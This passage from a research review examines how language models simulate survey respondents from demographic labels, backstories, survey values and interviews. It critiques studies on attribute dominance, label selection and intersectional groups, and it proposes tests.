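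Accuracy scores raise the same problem. If two personas each reduce a model's accuracy by 35%, adding the losses predicts a 70% reduction for a persona that combines them. If each instead removes 35% of the remaining accuracy, the predicted reduction is 58%. An observed reduction of 58% would therefore count as an interaction under the additive prediction but not under the multiplicative one.

The right scale depends on the purpose of the audit. Percentage points suit an audit of how many extra applicants lose an interview, because they convert directly into a number of people. Some interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves the order of the answers, for example when an attribute raises a rating in one group and lowers it in another. For the main combinations of gender identity and orientation, Rahul and colleagues also used models that treat the answers as ordered categories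 rather than numbers. The interactions kept their direction, so the choice of scale probably does not explain them.

### Dominance almost everywhere, or few interactions?

Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that eight models treat a persona with two attributes almost as if it had only one, while Rahul and colleagues detected interactions in 3.0% of pairs. Dominance by one attribute is a form of interaction, so the results seem to conflict. The choice of models does not explain this, because both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. That model scored 0.95 on Rennard and Xypolopoulos's index, where 1 means complete dominance, yet Rahul and colleagues detected interactions on trait scores in at most 41 of 738 pairs (5.6%) in any open model they tested.

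| | Pew simulations | Indian persona audit |
|---|---|---|
| Task | State how a group would answer | Rate one described person |
| Attributes in the prompt | One to three short labels | Six, each in its own sentence |
| Outcome | Answers to opinion questions | Personality and mental health ratings |
| Source of the additive prediction | Prompts with one attribute | Average effects within prompts with six attributes |
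| Result when the evidence is weak | The closest match wins anyway | No interaction detected |

The source of the additive prediction probably matters most. A model can pass the audit's test while ignoring an attribute, as explained earlier, or while weakening every attribute. Suppose it averages the effects of all the attributes it receives, and one attribute shifts the answer by 6 points when it appears alone and another by 12. In a prompt with six attributes, they contribute 1 and 2 points, for a total of 3. The regression would estimate effects of 1 and 2 with no interaction. But adding the effects from the one-attribute prompts predicts a shift of 18 points, 15 more than the pair produces.

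The audit therefore shows that the effects of the identities mostly add up when a prompt contains all six. It does not show that each identity has as much influence as it would alone. Malik and colleagues found shrinking effects, which suggests that identities do lose influence when combined, at least in Llama-3-70B.

Human survey data don't explain the conflict either, because GPT-4o-mini's shifts were far from additive even when compared only with one another. The difference in task could matter. When a model estimates how a group would answer an opinion question, it may rely on what it has learned about one well-known group, such as Republicans, but it has no such ready answer for a scene about a traveller at a ferry landing. The studies also cover different identities. The Indian personas have no political party, and the Pew simulations include neither caste nor sexual orientation.

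The true share of interacting pairs could be well above the audit's 3.0%, because a pair counts only if it passes a strict test designed for 738 comparisons. When interactions were planted in five random pairs on the benchmark's trait scores, the test detected about half of those measuring 0.5 standard deviations and only 2% of those measuring 0.2. The raw win rates in the Pew contest, by contrast, overstate dominance, because a single attribute often wins even when a model combines attributes purely additively.

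The Pew result is more relevant to someone who builds a persona from two or three labels, because it shows whether adding a label changes the answer as it should. The audit is more useful to someone comparing how a model treats people whose full descriptions differ in one or two details. Researchers could connect the two by giving one model the same questions about personas with one, two and six attributes and measuring how much of each attribute's separate effect remains. The Indian dataset already contains 1,000 personas with no identity attributes, so researchers would mainly need to add personas with one or two.

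## What happens as demographic labels are added one by one

Unlike the audits, four studies from 2026 measure agreement with people while varying the number or the choice of attributes.

### Every combination on five rating tasks

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* covers the most combinations. It uses four datasets in which people rated short texts for toxicity, sentiment, politeness or offensiveness, and a fifth that links emotions to events. Each dataset records five to nine attributes of every participant. Five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters predicted how a person with the stated attributes would respond. The researchers tested every subset of attributes, which gives 31 for politeness (five attributes) and 255 for toxicity (eight), and averaged the results over three prompt wordings.

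For the four rating tasks they measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ)

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of cases in which the person chose rating i and the model chose j, Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and the weight wᵢⱼ is (i − j)². A two-point error therefore counts four times as much as a one-point error. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

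| Toxicity | No labels | Best single label | Best larger set | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.230 | 0.271 (importance of religion) | 0.266 (education, religion) | 0.231 |
| Llama | 0.275 | 0.289 (race) | 0.299 (LGBTQ status, race) | 0.258 |
| Qwen | 0.157 | 0.246 (LGBTQ status) | 0.294 (age, LGBTQ status, religion) | 0.240 |
| Mistral | 0.276 | 0.316 (LGBTQ status) | 0.323 (LGBTQ status, politics) | 0.271 |
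| DeepSeek | 0.100 | 0.078 (parenthood) | none above 0.100 | 0.072 |

In the four models that benefited from labels, agreement peaked with one to three labels, and using all eight did worse than using the best set. Compared with using no labels, using all eight was significantly worse only in DeepSeek, and it was significantly better in Qwen.

On politeness, labels improved only Gemma.

| Politeness | No labels | Average of the five single labels | All five |
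|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.372 | 0.397 | 0.393 |
| Llama | 0.349 | 0.258 | 0.239 |
| Qwen | 0.435 | 0.392 | 0.375 |
| Mistral | 0.448 | 0.359 | 0.365 |
| DeepSeek | 0.244 | 0.114 | 0.119 |

In the other four models, the first label caused most of the drop in performance, and the next four changed little. Some of that first drop may have nothing to do with demographics, because adding any label also changes the task from rating the text to predicting how somebody else would rate it. Results on the emotion task suggest that this change matters, since Mistral's accuracy there rose from 48% to between 56% and 61% with any single label, including the occupation of the person's father. A better baseline would have the model predict how "a person" would respond, without describing that person.

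### The best of many combinations

Each peak is the best score among 255 sets of labels, and with that many sets, some will score well by luck. The significance tests don't correct for this, because they compare each set with the baseline separately. For Llama on toxicity, a gain became significant at about 0.015, which implies a standard error of about 0.0075. If no set made a real difference and the errors were independent, the best of the 255 would still appear about 0.02 better than no labels. Llama's best set gained 0.024. The errors are probably correlated, which would reduce the effect of luck, but a gain this small needs confirmation on new data. Qwen's gain of 0.137 is far too large to be luck.

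Picking the best set of each size also distorts the comparison between sizes. There are 28 ways to choose two of eight labels and 56 ways to choose three, but only one way to use all eight, so the best pair or triple is more likely to score well by chance than the full set. In DeepSeek's sentiment results, each of the nine labels lowered agreement when used alone, yet the best of the 126 five-label sets (education, gender, income, living situation and race) scored 0.291, above the 0.265 without labels. It would be risky to conclude from this that DeepSeek needs exactly those five labels.

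Comparing the full set with the average single label avoids this problem. On toxicity, the full set did better in all five models, although only Qwen's difference is large (0.240 against 0.189). On emotion, it did better in four of the five. On sentiment, it did worse in all five, for example 0.267 against 0.329 in Qwen. A long list is therefore harmful in itself on sentiment, while on toxicity a short list is better only if one knows which labels to include.

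### Whether subgroups pull in compatible directions

The attributes that most influence human ratings were not reliably the most helpful labels. The correlation between an attribute's influence and its label's benefit was calculated for each pairing of model and task, and none of the 25 correlations was significant.

The researchers propose directional coherence as part of the explanation. They trained a simple classifier to predict ratings from the words in a text, with a separate weight for each word in each subgroup. The word "threat", for example, could count more towards a toxic rating for women than for men. For each attribute, they took the 200 most influential words and calculated the rank correlation ρ between the weights of every pair of subgroups. They then averaged the correlations over all n pairs:

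ρ̄ = tanh((1/n) Σ arctanh ρᵢ)

The transformation corrects for the bunching of correlations near 1 and −1. A positive average means that the same words tend to shift the subgroups' ratings in the same direction, while a negative average means that words that raise ratings in one subgroup tend to lower them in another.

Race (+0.250) and LGBTQ status (+0.208) had the highest coherence on toxicity, and both appear in several of the best sets. The lowest coherence was for gender on sentiment (−0.633). The researchers argue that no single persona prompt can satisfy subgroups that pull in opposite directions.

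This argument is weak, because each prompt names only one subgroup. A model that knew how men and women differ could use the label "woman" well, and a label would carry no information if all subgroups agreed. The measure also tends to give negative scores to attributes with two large subgroups. For each word, the classifier includes a weight shared by all raters, so a subgroup's own weight measures its departure from that shared value. When there are two large subgroups, one tends to be above the shared value where the other is below it. On toxicity and sentiment, all the clearly negative scores belong to such attributes, namely gender, parenthood and Hispanic origin.

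Directional coherence scores also sometimes fail to predict which labels help. Importance of religion was Gemma's best label on toxicity, even though its coherence was about zero. Country had the highest coherence on the emotion task (+0.356), but adding it cut Gemma's accuracy from 73% to 47%. Directional coherence may be worth testing further, but it isn't yet a reliable way to choose labels.

### Eight labels against none in the World Values Survey

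In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) removed the demographic labels and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They used 31 questions and the records of 2,596 American respondents to the World Values Survey. Each persona had up to eight attributes: gender, age, education, employment status, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. They tested Llama-2-13B, from 2023, and the small Qwen3-4B.

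With labels, the share of answers that exactly matched the respondents' went from 37.0% to 36.6% in Llama and from 39.1% to 39.8% in Qwen, compared with 27.3% for random guessing. A second score, which gives partial credit for near misses on ordered scales, fell from 0.621 to 0.612 in Llama and stayed at 0.627 in Qwen. None of these differences is significant, so the abstract's claim that personas "in many cases" significantly degrade performance is stronger than the overall results support. Results barely changed on most questions but changed a lot on a few. On confidence in the United Nations, for example, labels produced more exact matches in both models.

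The results by subgroup vary more.

| Exact matches, no labels → eight labels | Llama-2-13B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Never had a job | 39.2% → 30.6% | 38.1% → 35.6% |
| Jewish | 37.3% → 36.8% | 40.4% → 39.8% |
| White | 38.0% → 37.3% | 40.3% → 40.7% |
| Black | 33.7% → 33.9% | 35.2% → 36.8% |
| Low income | 34.7% → 36.6% | 36.9% → 38.5% |
| Unemployed | 34.7% → 36.5% | 36.9% → 39.2% |
| Least education | 32.9% → 36.2% | 33.7% → 36.1% |

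Scores fell the most for people who had never had a job, and in Llama this drop was significant on both scores. Llama's drop for Jewish respondents was also significant, but only on the score with partial credit (0.626 to 0.601). On the same score, the drop for professional and technical workers was smaller (0.633 to 0.616) and significant only at the 10% level. In Qwen, the only significant change was an improvement for farm owners, a group of four people.

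Taday Morocho and colleagues conclude that personas redistribute error and can distort small groups disproportionately, but the evidence is thin. Only six of the 184 comparisons (46 subgroups, two models and two scores) passed a 10% significance test, whereas about 18 would pass by chance if labels made no difference. The gains for people with low incomes, little education or no work are consistent across the two models, both of which matched these people poorly without labels, but none of these gains is individually significant.

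The design has no prompts with two or three labels, so it cannot show whether a shorter list would have done better than eight.

### Choosing five attributes out of hundreds

Fröhling and colleagues kept the number of attributes at five and varied how they chose them. They used four general surveys from the United States and Germany, each with 207 to 582 variables, and six open models with up to 70 billion parameters. A persona could include attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics. For each survey, they predicted answers to ten questions on which respondents largely agreed, such as whether they would object to neighbours of a different religion, and ten that divided them, such as whether good manners are an especially important quality in children.

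| Method | How it chooses the five attributes |
|---|---|
| Correlation | Answers that correlate most with the answer to the target question |
| Feature importance | Answers on which a random forest, a statistical model built from many decision trees, relies most |
| Semantic similarity | Questions closest in meaning to the target question |
| Response variation | Questions that divide respondents most, whatever the target |
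| Set selection | A language model picks five from the full list |
| Scoring | A language model rates each question's importance from 0 to 100 |

Correlation worked best, and both it and feature importance beat the two methods that relied on a language model. Fröhling and colleagues show the size of the lead only in a graph, without figures. The language models also chose attributes inconsistently. Across repeated runs, the smallest models picked their most frequent choice for a question only about 15% of the time, compared with 57% for the largest Llama model.

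On average, every method beat a prompt with no persona, which seems to contradict the World Values Survey comparison. But the two studies use different attributes, and an attitude usually predicts another attitude better than age or income does. They also measure success differently. Taday Morocho and colleagues check whether each simulated answer matches the real respondent's, while Fröhling and colleagues compare the overall distributions of simulated and real answers.

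Adding labels can make a model's overall distribution of answers more accurate while making its predictions for individuals less accurate. Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a question, and no label predicts which ones. A model that answers yes for everyone matches 70% of them, but its distribution is badly wrong. If labels lead the model to answer no for a random 30%, the distribution is exactly right, but the share of matches falls to 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

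Some of the benefit in Fröhling and colleagues' study may come from giving the model a different prompt for each person, which makes it less likely to repeat one answer. The response-variation method supports this, because it uses the same five attributes for every question in a survey, relevant or not, and still does better than using no persona. Choosing attributes by correlation does better still, so relevance probably helps too. The study did not test five randomly chosen attributes, which would have been a cleaner control. It also did not test a prompt with all the attributes, so it doesn't show that five is a good number.

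The correlation method also has a practical drawback, because it needs people's answers to the question the model is supposed to predict. Anyone who has those answers for the whole sample has little reason to simulate them. The researchers describe no separate group of respondents for testing, so they apparently used the same answers to choose the attributes and to score the result.

### Longer profiles on climate opinion

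In *Restoring Heterogeneity in LLM-based Social Simulation*, Qin, Li and Cheng (2026) varied both the number of attributes and how they chose them. They surveyed 594 Americans in October 2025 and had two open models, Llama 3.1-70B and Mixtral 8x22B, simulate three seven-point ratings of how pleasant, favourable and positive climate change seemed. The shortest profile consisted of four answers from an established questionnaire that sorts Americans into six groups, from "alarmed" to "dismissive". Another contained only five demographic labels. The longest combined the demographics with 59 psychological and behavioural items chosen from theories of climate attitudes. The other three were each built around 15 items, selected from theory, from a longer version of the questionnaire, or with a machine-learning method that found the items that best distinguished the six groups.

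Adding a moderate amount of detail could improve the simulation, but adding more did not reliably help and sometimes made it worse. Short profiles often performed as well as or better than long ones. No profile was best on every measure. The established questionnaire best preserved the overall distribution of answers, while the machine-learning selection best reproduced differences between groups and links between attributes and answers.

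All the simulations still produced less varied opinions than real people hold. One way to detect this is to compare how strongly an attribute predicts the answer in real and simulated data. For example, the model exaggerates the link between party and climate opinion if that link is moderate among people but almost perfect in the simulation.

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* also found that more detail can do harm, and this result extends that finding to much larger models. But most of the added items were attitudes and behaviours, and the three outcome questions are nearly the same, so the result gives little evidence of what a sixth or seventh demographic label would do on other topics.

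### Why a further label can hurt

An extra label could reduce agreement in at least four ways. It may carry no information about the answer and only add noise to the model's answer. It may trigger a stereotype, so the model exaggerates a small difference between groups or invents one. It may displace a useful attribute, which would be consistent with the dominance results. Or people who share the label may disagree for personal reasons, so any confident shift in the model's answer would be wrong for many of them.

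None of the four studies separates these causes, and *Demographic Prompting at Scale* shows why they are hard to tell apart. On toxicity, the label for importance of religion raised Gemma's agreement by 0.041, but the gain disappeared when all eight labels were used. The other labels may have displaced religion, or religion may have kept its effect while gender and race cancelled it out, since each of those lowered agreement by more than 0.03 when used alone. On sentiment, political views lowered Gemma's agreement from 0.388 to 0.300, more than any other label. This is consistent with the exaggerated effect of politics in other simulations, but the scores don't show whether the model's answers became more stereotyped or just noisier. The study's measurements of which neurons respond to a label are correlational too.

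Individual variation is large. Fröhling and colleagues cite Hwang and colleagues (2023), who found that people with the same basic demographics agreed with one another at a kappa of only about 0.5, and Hu and Collier (2024), who found that persona variables usually explained less than 10% of the variation in people's ratings of texts. This limits what labels can achieve, although richer material such as interviews may capture some of what they miss. Individual variation does not by itself explain why the model's agreement with people falls below its level without labels. For that to happen, the model must also react to labels more strongly than the evidence justifies.

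The combinations already tested could help identify displacement. On toxicity, 128 pairs of prompts differ only in whether they mention religion. If mentioning religion helps less as the number of other labels grows, those labels are displacing it. Readers cannot check this from the published tables, which list only the best of the larger sets. To identify the other causes, researchers could replace the extra label with a neutral phrase of the same length, or with the label of a randomly chosen person. If agreement falls just as much with the neutral phrase, the label's content is not causing the drop. If the true label does no better than a random one, the model is getting no useful information from it. If the model is stereotyping, simulated groups would differ from each other more than real ones do.

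### A procedure for choosing attributes

Anyone building personas should first decide whether the simulation has to match individual answers, group distributions or differences between groups, because the best attributes to include can differ for each. They should then split the available answers by person into a selection group and a test group, since one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If the personas will later answer new questions, they should also hold back some questions for testing.

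A researcher can narrow the list of attributes by checking which ones correlate, in the selection group, with answers to the target question, or to similar questions if nobody has answered the target yet. The researcher can then compare a few small sets with four controls: the same wording without attributes, all the attributes, a random set of the same size, and the chosen attributes shuffled between people. If several sets perform about equally well, the smallest is the best choice.

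The researcher should fix the set before looking at the test group and score it there only once. A gain that was mostly luck, as Llama's 0.024 on toxicity could be, should then shrink or disappear. The final results should give each subgroup's score and size, so that readers don't give a loss among four farm owners the same weight as one among 400 professionals. They should also include a statistical baseline, such as multilevel regression, fitted to the selection group's answers.

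## Whether life stories and richer profiles help

A demographic label gives a model little information about a person, and adding more labels does not reliably improve a simulation. Researchers have therefore tried using life stories invented by a model, values and attitudes that real people reported in surveys, and interviews with people about their own lives. Unlike the surveys and interviews, the invented stories add no new information about real people.

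Richer profiles could help most with small groups. A life story might stop a model from answering for a Black Republican as it would for any Republican, because the story presents race, politics and upbringing together. Few studies have tested this, since most score individuals, whole populations or groups that share a single attribute.

### Stories that a model invents

The best-known method is Anthology, introduced in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024). A model first writes many life stories in reply to an open request such as "Tell me about yourself". Researchers then put each story in a model's prompt and have it answer multiple-choice questions about age, race and so on, to estimate the narrator's demographics. They select the stories whose narrators match the population they want to study, and the model answers a survey as each of those narrators.

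*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) extends the stories into invented multi-turn interviews and uses another automated step to check them for consistency. *Anamnesis* (2026), an open-source platform for running such simulations, takes its interview questions from the American Voices Project, a study that interviews Americans about their lives.

Matching stories to people is likely to be hardest for rare combinations. If 0.5% of the invented narrators are Black Republicans, a pool of 10,000 stories includes only 50 by Black Republicans, and many of those may never mention politics. For those stories, the model has to infer the narrator's party, and if it does so from race, it will label Black Republicans as Democrats.

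The details a model adds can also distort a persona whose demographics are correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million personas with six open models and varied how much of each persona the model wrote. The simplest personas contained only age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data on how these traits occur together. The next version added income, education and occupation from fixed categories. A third added subjective details such as political affiliation and hobbies, and the last was a free-form description.

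With Llama 3.1-70B, the census-only personas came closest to the real result of the 2024 presidential election. The simulated vote moved further left as the model wrote more of the persona, until the Democrat won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections shifted the same way. Personas with more invented detail were also more likely to prefer an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, though the researchers had no human answers to compare with these.

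This probably happens because a model that writes the personas also decides the mix of views among them, whereas Argyle and colleagues took that mix from a survey. If half of a group votes Republican but only 30% of its invented members have Republican views, the result will be off by about 20 points, even if the model simulates every persona perfectly. Li and colleagues scored only states and the nation, so they do not show how large this error is for groups defined by several identities.

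*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) finds the opposite, that more detailed and realistic profiles bring simulated personality scores closer to human ones. The results differ because a personality questionnaire gives a model less room to drift politically than an election does. Even when the overall distribution of personality is realistic, the model may still assign traits to the wrong groups.

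### Persona manifold collapse

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, argue that richer personas become more alike inside the model. They call this persona manifold collapse, which is different from dominance. They build each persona from fixed paragraphs, one for each attribute value, so every female persona has the same sentences about growing up and living as a woman.

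For each persona, the model answered 72 open questions about advertising, websites and personal life. The researchers averaged the model's final-layer activations over these answers to get one vector per persona, then measured the average distance between the vectors.

| Attributes in the persona | Qwen-72B, instruction-tuned | Qwen-72B, base |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 14.38 | 9.13 |
| + education | 7.55 | 7.13 |
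| + decision style | 6.33 | 6.89 |
| + background | 5.90 | 5.97 |

In the tuned model, the distance fell by 59%, and most of the drop came with the first added attribute. (A figure caption in the same paper gives somewhat different values for the later steps.)

The distances might shrink because longer prompts share more text. Bhattacharyya and colleagues partly tested this by rewriting the same personas at lengths from 12 to 2,050 tokens. The distance ranged from 9.9 to 15.4 and did not fall with length, so length alone does not explain why the distances shrink. They do not report how much wording the rewritten personas shared, so shared text remains a possible cause.

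Averaging could also shrink the distance between personas. If the model gave every paragraph equal weight and the added paragraphs barely distinguished the personas, age and gender would carry two-fifths of the weight instead of all of it. The distance would then fall to 14.38 × 2/5, or about 5.8. That is close to the final figure of 5.90, although the intermediate steps would be 9.6 and 7.2 rather than 7.55 and 6.33. If the model instead added independent attributes at full weight, the personas would move further apart.

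Personas with closer vectors do not necessarily have more similar opinions. If one persona trusts advertisements and distrusts websites while another does the reverse, averaging over the questions could hide the difference. There is also no human baseline for how far apart the vectors should be.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore also compared answers, using groups defined by up to four attributes. They selected pairs of groups whose human members disagreed strongly, then checked whether simulated answers differed most for the pairs that disagreed most. The correlation between human and simulated disagreement ranged from −0.37 to 0.30 across political opinions, moral dilemmas and ratings of websites. Few other tests in this literature include intersectional groups.

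But selecting the strongest disagreements favours small groups, which can differ a lot by chance. If two groups of ten people come from the same evenly divided population, their approval rates will differ by about 18 points on average. The method as described has no minimum group size, so even a perfect simulation might have correlated weakly with the human data. The test also doesn't compare short and long personas for the same groups, so it cannot show that detail caused the poor match.

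The researchers base their practical recommendation on predictions of whether a company's social media post would get high or low engagement. Personas with only an age and a gender were right 61.8% of the time. Detailed customer profiles were right 52.7% of the time when the researchers generated them automatically and 50.7% when they tailored them to the brand. The age-and-gender personas also did better at predicting whether marketing emails would get many clicks, with 70.0% correct compared with 58.6% for the automatically generated profiles.

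These results are weak evidence against detail in general. The customer profiles describe a brand's ideal buyers, such as a semi-professional gamer in Helsinki for a computer maker, but the people who react to a post may be a much broader group. Wording also affected accuracy on engagement, which ranged from 53.8% to 63.7% when the researchers kept the attributes fixed and changed only the length. That spread is about as large as the advantage of the simple personas.

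In a test of moral judgements, adding 1,200 to 1,500 tokens of description to personas without changing their attributes moved their agreement with people by at most 0.04. Agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.82 across personas, and those that matched people well or poorly before the expansion still did afterwards. Invented detail seems to make little difference here, for better or worse.

### Values and attitudes from a survey

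*Answering the persona, not the person* built its 14,000 personas from Europeans' survey answers. Each persona had 31 attributes, including 21 ratings of personal values, such as following traditions or caring for nature. For each persona, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 other questions that the matched respondent had also answered.

The study measured how strongly the profile determined the answers. It predicted each answer from the 31 attributes with a regression and expressed the result on the scale of human variation:

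explained variance = R² × Var(simulated answers) / Var(human answers)

The result was 0.192 for people, 0.617 for Gemini and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini. People with the same profile still disagree about many things, while the models answer as if the profile nearly determined the answer.

The models also relied heavily on whichever value was closest in meaning to the question. For personal responsibility for climate change, the rating for caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25% in people's. Country accounted for more of the predictable variation in people's answers than that rating did, at 32%. Over all 15 questions, country accounted for 32% of the predictable variation in people's answers and 9% in GPT-5-mini's.

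Richer profiles don't stop one attribute from crowding out others. When the researchers withheld the strongest attribute, the second-strongest became dominant on 13 of the 15 questions. A persona with detailed values may not reflect the differences between, say, traditional Poles and traditional Spaniards. The profiles contained no race, religion or party, so the study doesn't show what would happen to those attributes.

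The simulated answers correlated with the matched person's own answers at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, but even a perfect prediction from these attributes would reach only about 0.44 (the square root of 0.192). For studying groups, the correlation with the typical human answer for each profile is more useful, because individual differences average out. It was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, which leaves considerable room for error. The study pools its results and does not score intersectional cells.

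### Predispositions that cut across party lines

People often depart from their party's line on particular issues. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found that simulated Americans do so too rarely. The models received the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of respondents to three surveys. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones. Simulated opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real ones.

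GPT-6.1-Sol, the closed model in the study, exaggerated the most. But it answered all of a persona's questions in one call, which may have made its answers more consistent with one another.

Backstories can appear to solve this problem by making the answers more random. Suppose two opinions have a correlation of 0.6, and half of the variation in each answer is then random. The measured correlation falls to 0.3, even though the simulated people are no more realistic. Bang and colleagues therefore also checked whether each persona would give the same answer twice. One of their surveys had asked people the same questions ten days apart, which provided a human benchmark. These are the results for the open model Qwen3.8-27B on that survey:

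| Persona | Error in correlations between answers | Consistency relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic labels | 1.65 | 0.52 |
| Argyle-style backstory | 1.51 | 0.33 |
| Model-written life story | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| Anthology | 1.87 | 0.59 |
| Latent predispositions | 1.68 | 0.95 |
| Two samples of real people | 1.10 | 1.00 |

Personas with life stories had the lowest error of the simulations, but their answers were less than half as consistent as people's. When the researchers made these personas answer about as consistently as people do, the error rose to 2.29. In the other open model, Gemma-4, the life-story personas were already consistent, but their error was almost the same as with labels alone (2.62 and 2.64).

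The proposed alternative adds stable individual traits to each persona's usual labels. It randomly assigns each persona a level of interest in politics, a set of value priorities and, for each issue, a departure from the views of people with similar politics. Personas that follow politics less depart from those views more often. This reflects an old finding in political science that people who follow politics closely are the ones who hold ideologically consistent views.

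The method then makes each persona more decisive by raising each answer probability to the power 1/0.15 and rescaling the results, so a 60% to 40% split becomes about 94% to 6%. A final step adjusts the totals to match published survey results for each party.

At 90% of human consistency, this method had the lowest correlation error with both open models on all three surveys. Adding random hobbies and routines instead gave an error of 2.10, so longer prompts don't explain the gain. With party-level adjustment on GPT-6.1-Sol, however, the best alternative had a lower error than this method (1.91 compared with 2.22).

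The method has a basic limit for intersectional cells because it draws predispositions from the same distribution whatever the persona's race. Black and White Republican personas therefore depart from the party line equally often and in the same directions. If Black Republicans are typically to the left of other Republicans on policing, random departures will not reproduce that, because they make members of the cell differ more from one another but leave its average mostly unchanged. Adjusting the answers to real figures for Black Republicans would help, but surveys usually lack those figures.

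### Interviews and past answers

A person's own account can supply information that no label contains. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and repeated them two weeks later. The interview used the American Voices Project's questions. *Anamnesis* uses the same questions but has a model invent the answers.

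In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic labels | 60.4% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
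| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic labels were barely better than giving everybody the most common answer, and a paragraph people wrote about themselves did no better. Interviews and past answers helped considerably, probably because they covered far more of a person's experiences and views. Together they closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of labels and the consistency of people's own answers.

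An earlier version of the study became known for the claim that interview-based simulations reached 85% of participants' own consistency, a figure that *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) still cites. Such a ratio makes a simulation look better than it is. In the table, giving everyone the most common answer reaches 75% on this measure (59.3 divided by 79.5), without distinguishing between any two people.

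Interviews and survey answers also reduced the exaggerated link between attitudes and ideology, closing 60% of the gap between label-based simulations and real participants. But they did not improve predictions of how people played economic games for real money.

Other evaluations of such "digital twins" (simulations of particular people) are less encouraging. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes work by Peng and colleagues in which 19 preregistered studies showed an average correlation of only about 0.2 between twins and the people they represented. With richer data, the twins differed from one another more realistically but still did not reproduce people's exact answers.

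In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), detailed profiles of the original participants predicted preferences between designs no better than personas with no features. Personal data may help mainly when they cover subjects close to the new question. General Social Survey answers and a broad life interview are closely related to a person's other social attitudes, but they contain less information about which of two website designs that person would choose.

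*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* supports this explanation. A model wrote profiles from real people's film reviews, shopping histories or answers to other surveys, and the study used 30 profiles to represent each demographic group. On the General Social Survey, answers generated from a single demographic label had an average total variation distance of 0.151 from the real answers. Profiles based on shopping histories were further off, at 0.163, as were those based on film reviews, at 0.169.

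Many of these profiles ended up in the wrong group because the model had to infer the person's demographics. Using the correct demographics to assign profiles from one Pew wave lowered their error from 0.167 to 0.154. Assigning profiles to an intersectional group is harder because two attributes have to be right. If a model infers each attribute correctly 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get both right for only 64% of profiles.

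Profiles drawn from the target survey itself worked better. When the profile included 80% of a person's answers, error on the remaining questions was lower than with a single label in all three splits (0.111 compared with 0.131 in one split). The advantage was largest for small groups. However, the researchers acknowledge that they tested only single-attribute groups, which may understate the difficulty of simulating intersectional ones.

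### What follows for intersectional cells

| Study | Added material | What the main results score |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Invented details | States and the nation |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Invented descriptions | Groups with up to four attributes, posts and emails |
| *Answering the persona, not the person* | Measured values | Individuals and pooled profiles |
| Bang and colleagues | Random predispositions | Populations and parties |
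| Park and colleagues | Interviews and past answers | Individuals and the whole sample |
| *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* | Profiles from behaviour or past answers | Groups with one attribute |

None of these results shows that a richer profile makes a model combine two identities more accurately. Real interviews and past answers are the most promising, because they improve predictions for individuals, and any group of people who share two identities is made up of individuals. But predictions could improve on average across a thousand people without improving for a group of ten among them. Invented stories are the least promising, since the model fills them with its own assumptions about the group.

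Interviews also cannot make up for having too few people from a group. A Pew wave might include roughly thirty Black Republicans. At that rate, a sample the size of Park and colleagues' would include only 3 to 13, depending on the size of that wave. Even if a model reproduced the answers of 13 people perfectly, its estimate for the group would have the same sampling error as a poll of 13. On an evenly divided question, that is a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and questioning the model repeatedly would not reduce it.

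A direct test would compare all the methods on the same demographic groups. Researchers could recruit 200 each of Black Republicans, White Republicans, Black Democrats and White Democrats. The resulting 800 interviews would be fewer than Park and colleagues conducted. Every participant would complete an interview and a values questionnaire, then answer a separate set of opinion questions twice.

The model would answer those opinion questions for each person under several conditions: labels alone, labels with an invented interview, labels with measured values, and labels with the person's own interview. *More Is Not More* (2026) is a useful template because its fuller profiles mostly build on shorter ones while the question stays the same. Another condition would give the model an interview with a different member of the same cell. If these swapped interviews matched the cell's answers as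 well as people's own interviews did, the interviews would be adding information about the group, or simply more variety, rather than information about each individual. Invented interviews of the same length would help distinguish the effect of group information from that of added variety.

The researchers would score each cell's simulated distribution against its real one, alongside the noise floor and an additive prediction from separate survey data. They could also repeat Rennard and Xypolopoulos's comparison of a model's own shifts under each condition. If stories or interviews reduce one identity's dominance over the other, then where the real answers are additive, the shift for Black Republicans should move closer to the sum of the shifts for Black people and for Republicans. To test whether a few interviews can represent a whole cell, they could build personas from half of its members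 and predict the other half's answers.

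## How identities are represented inside the model

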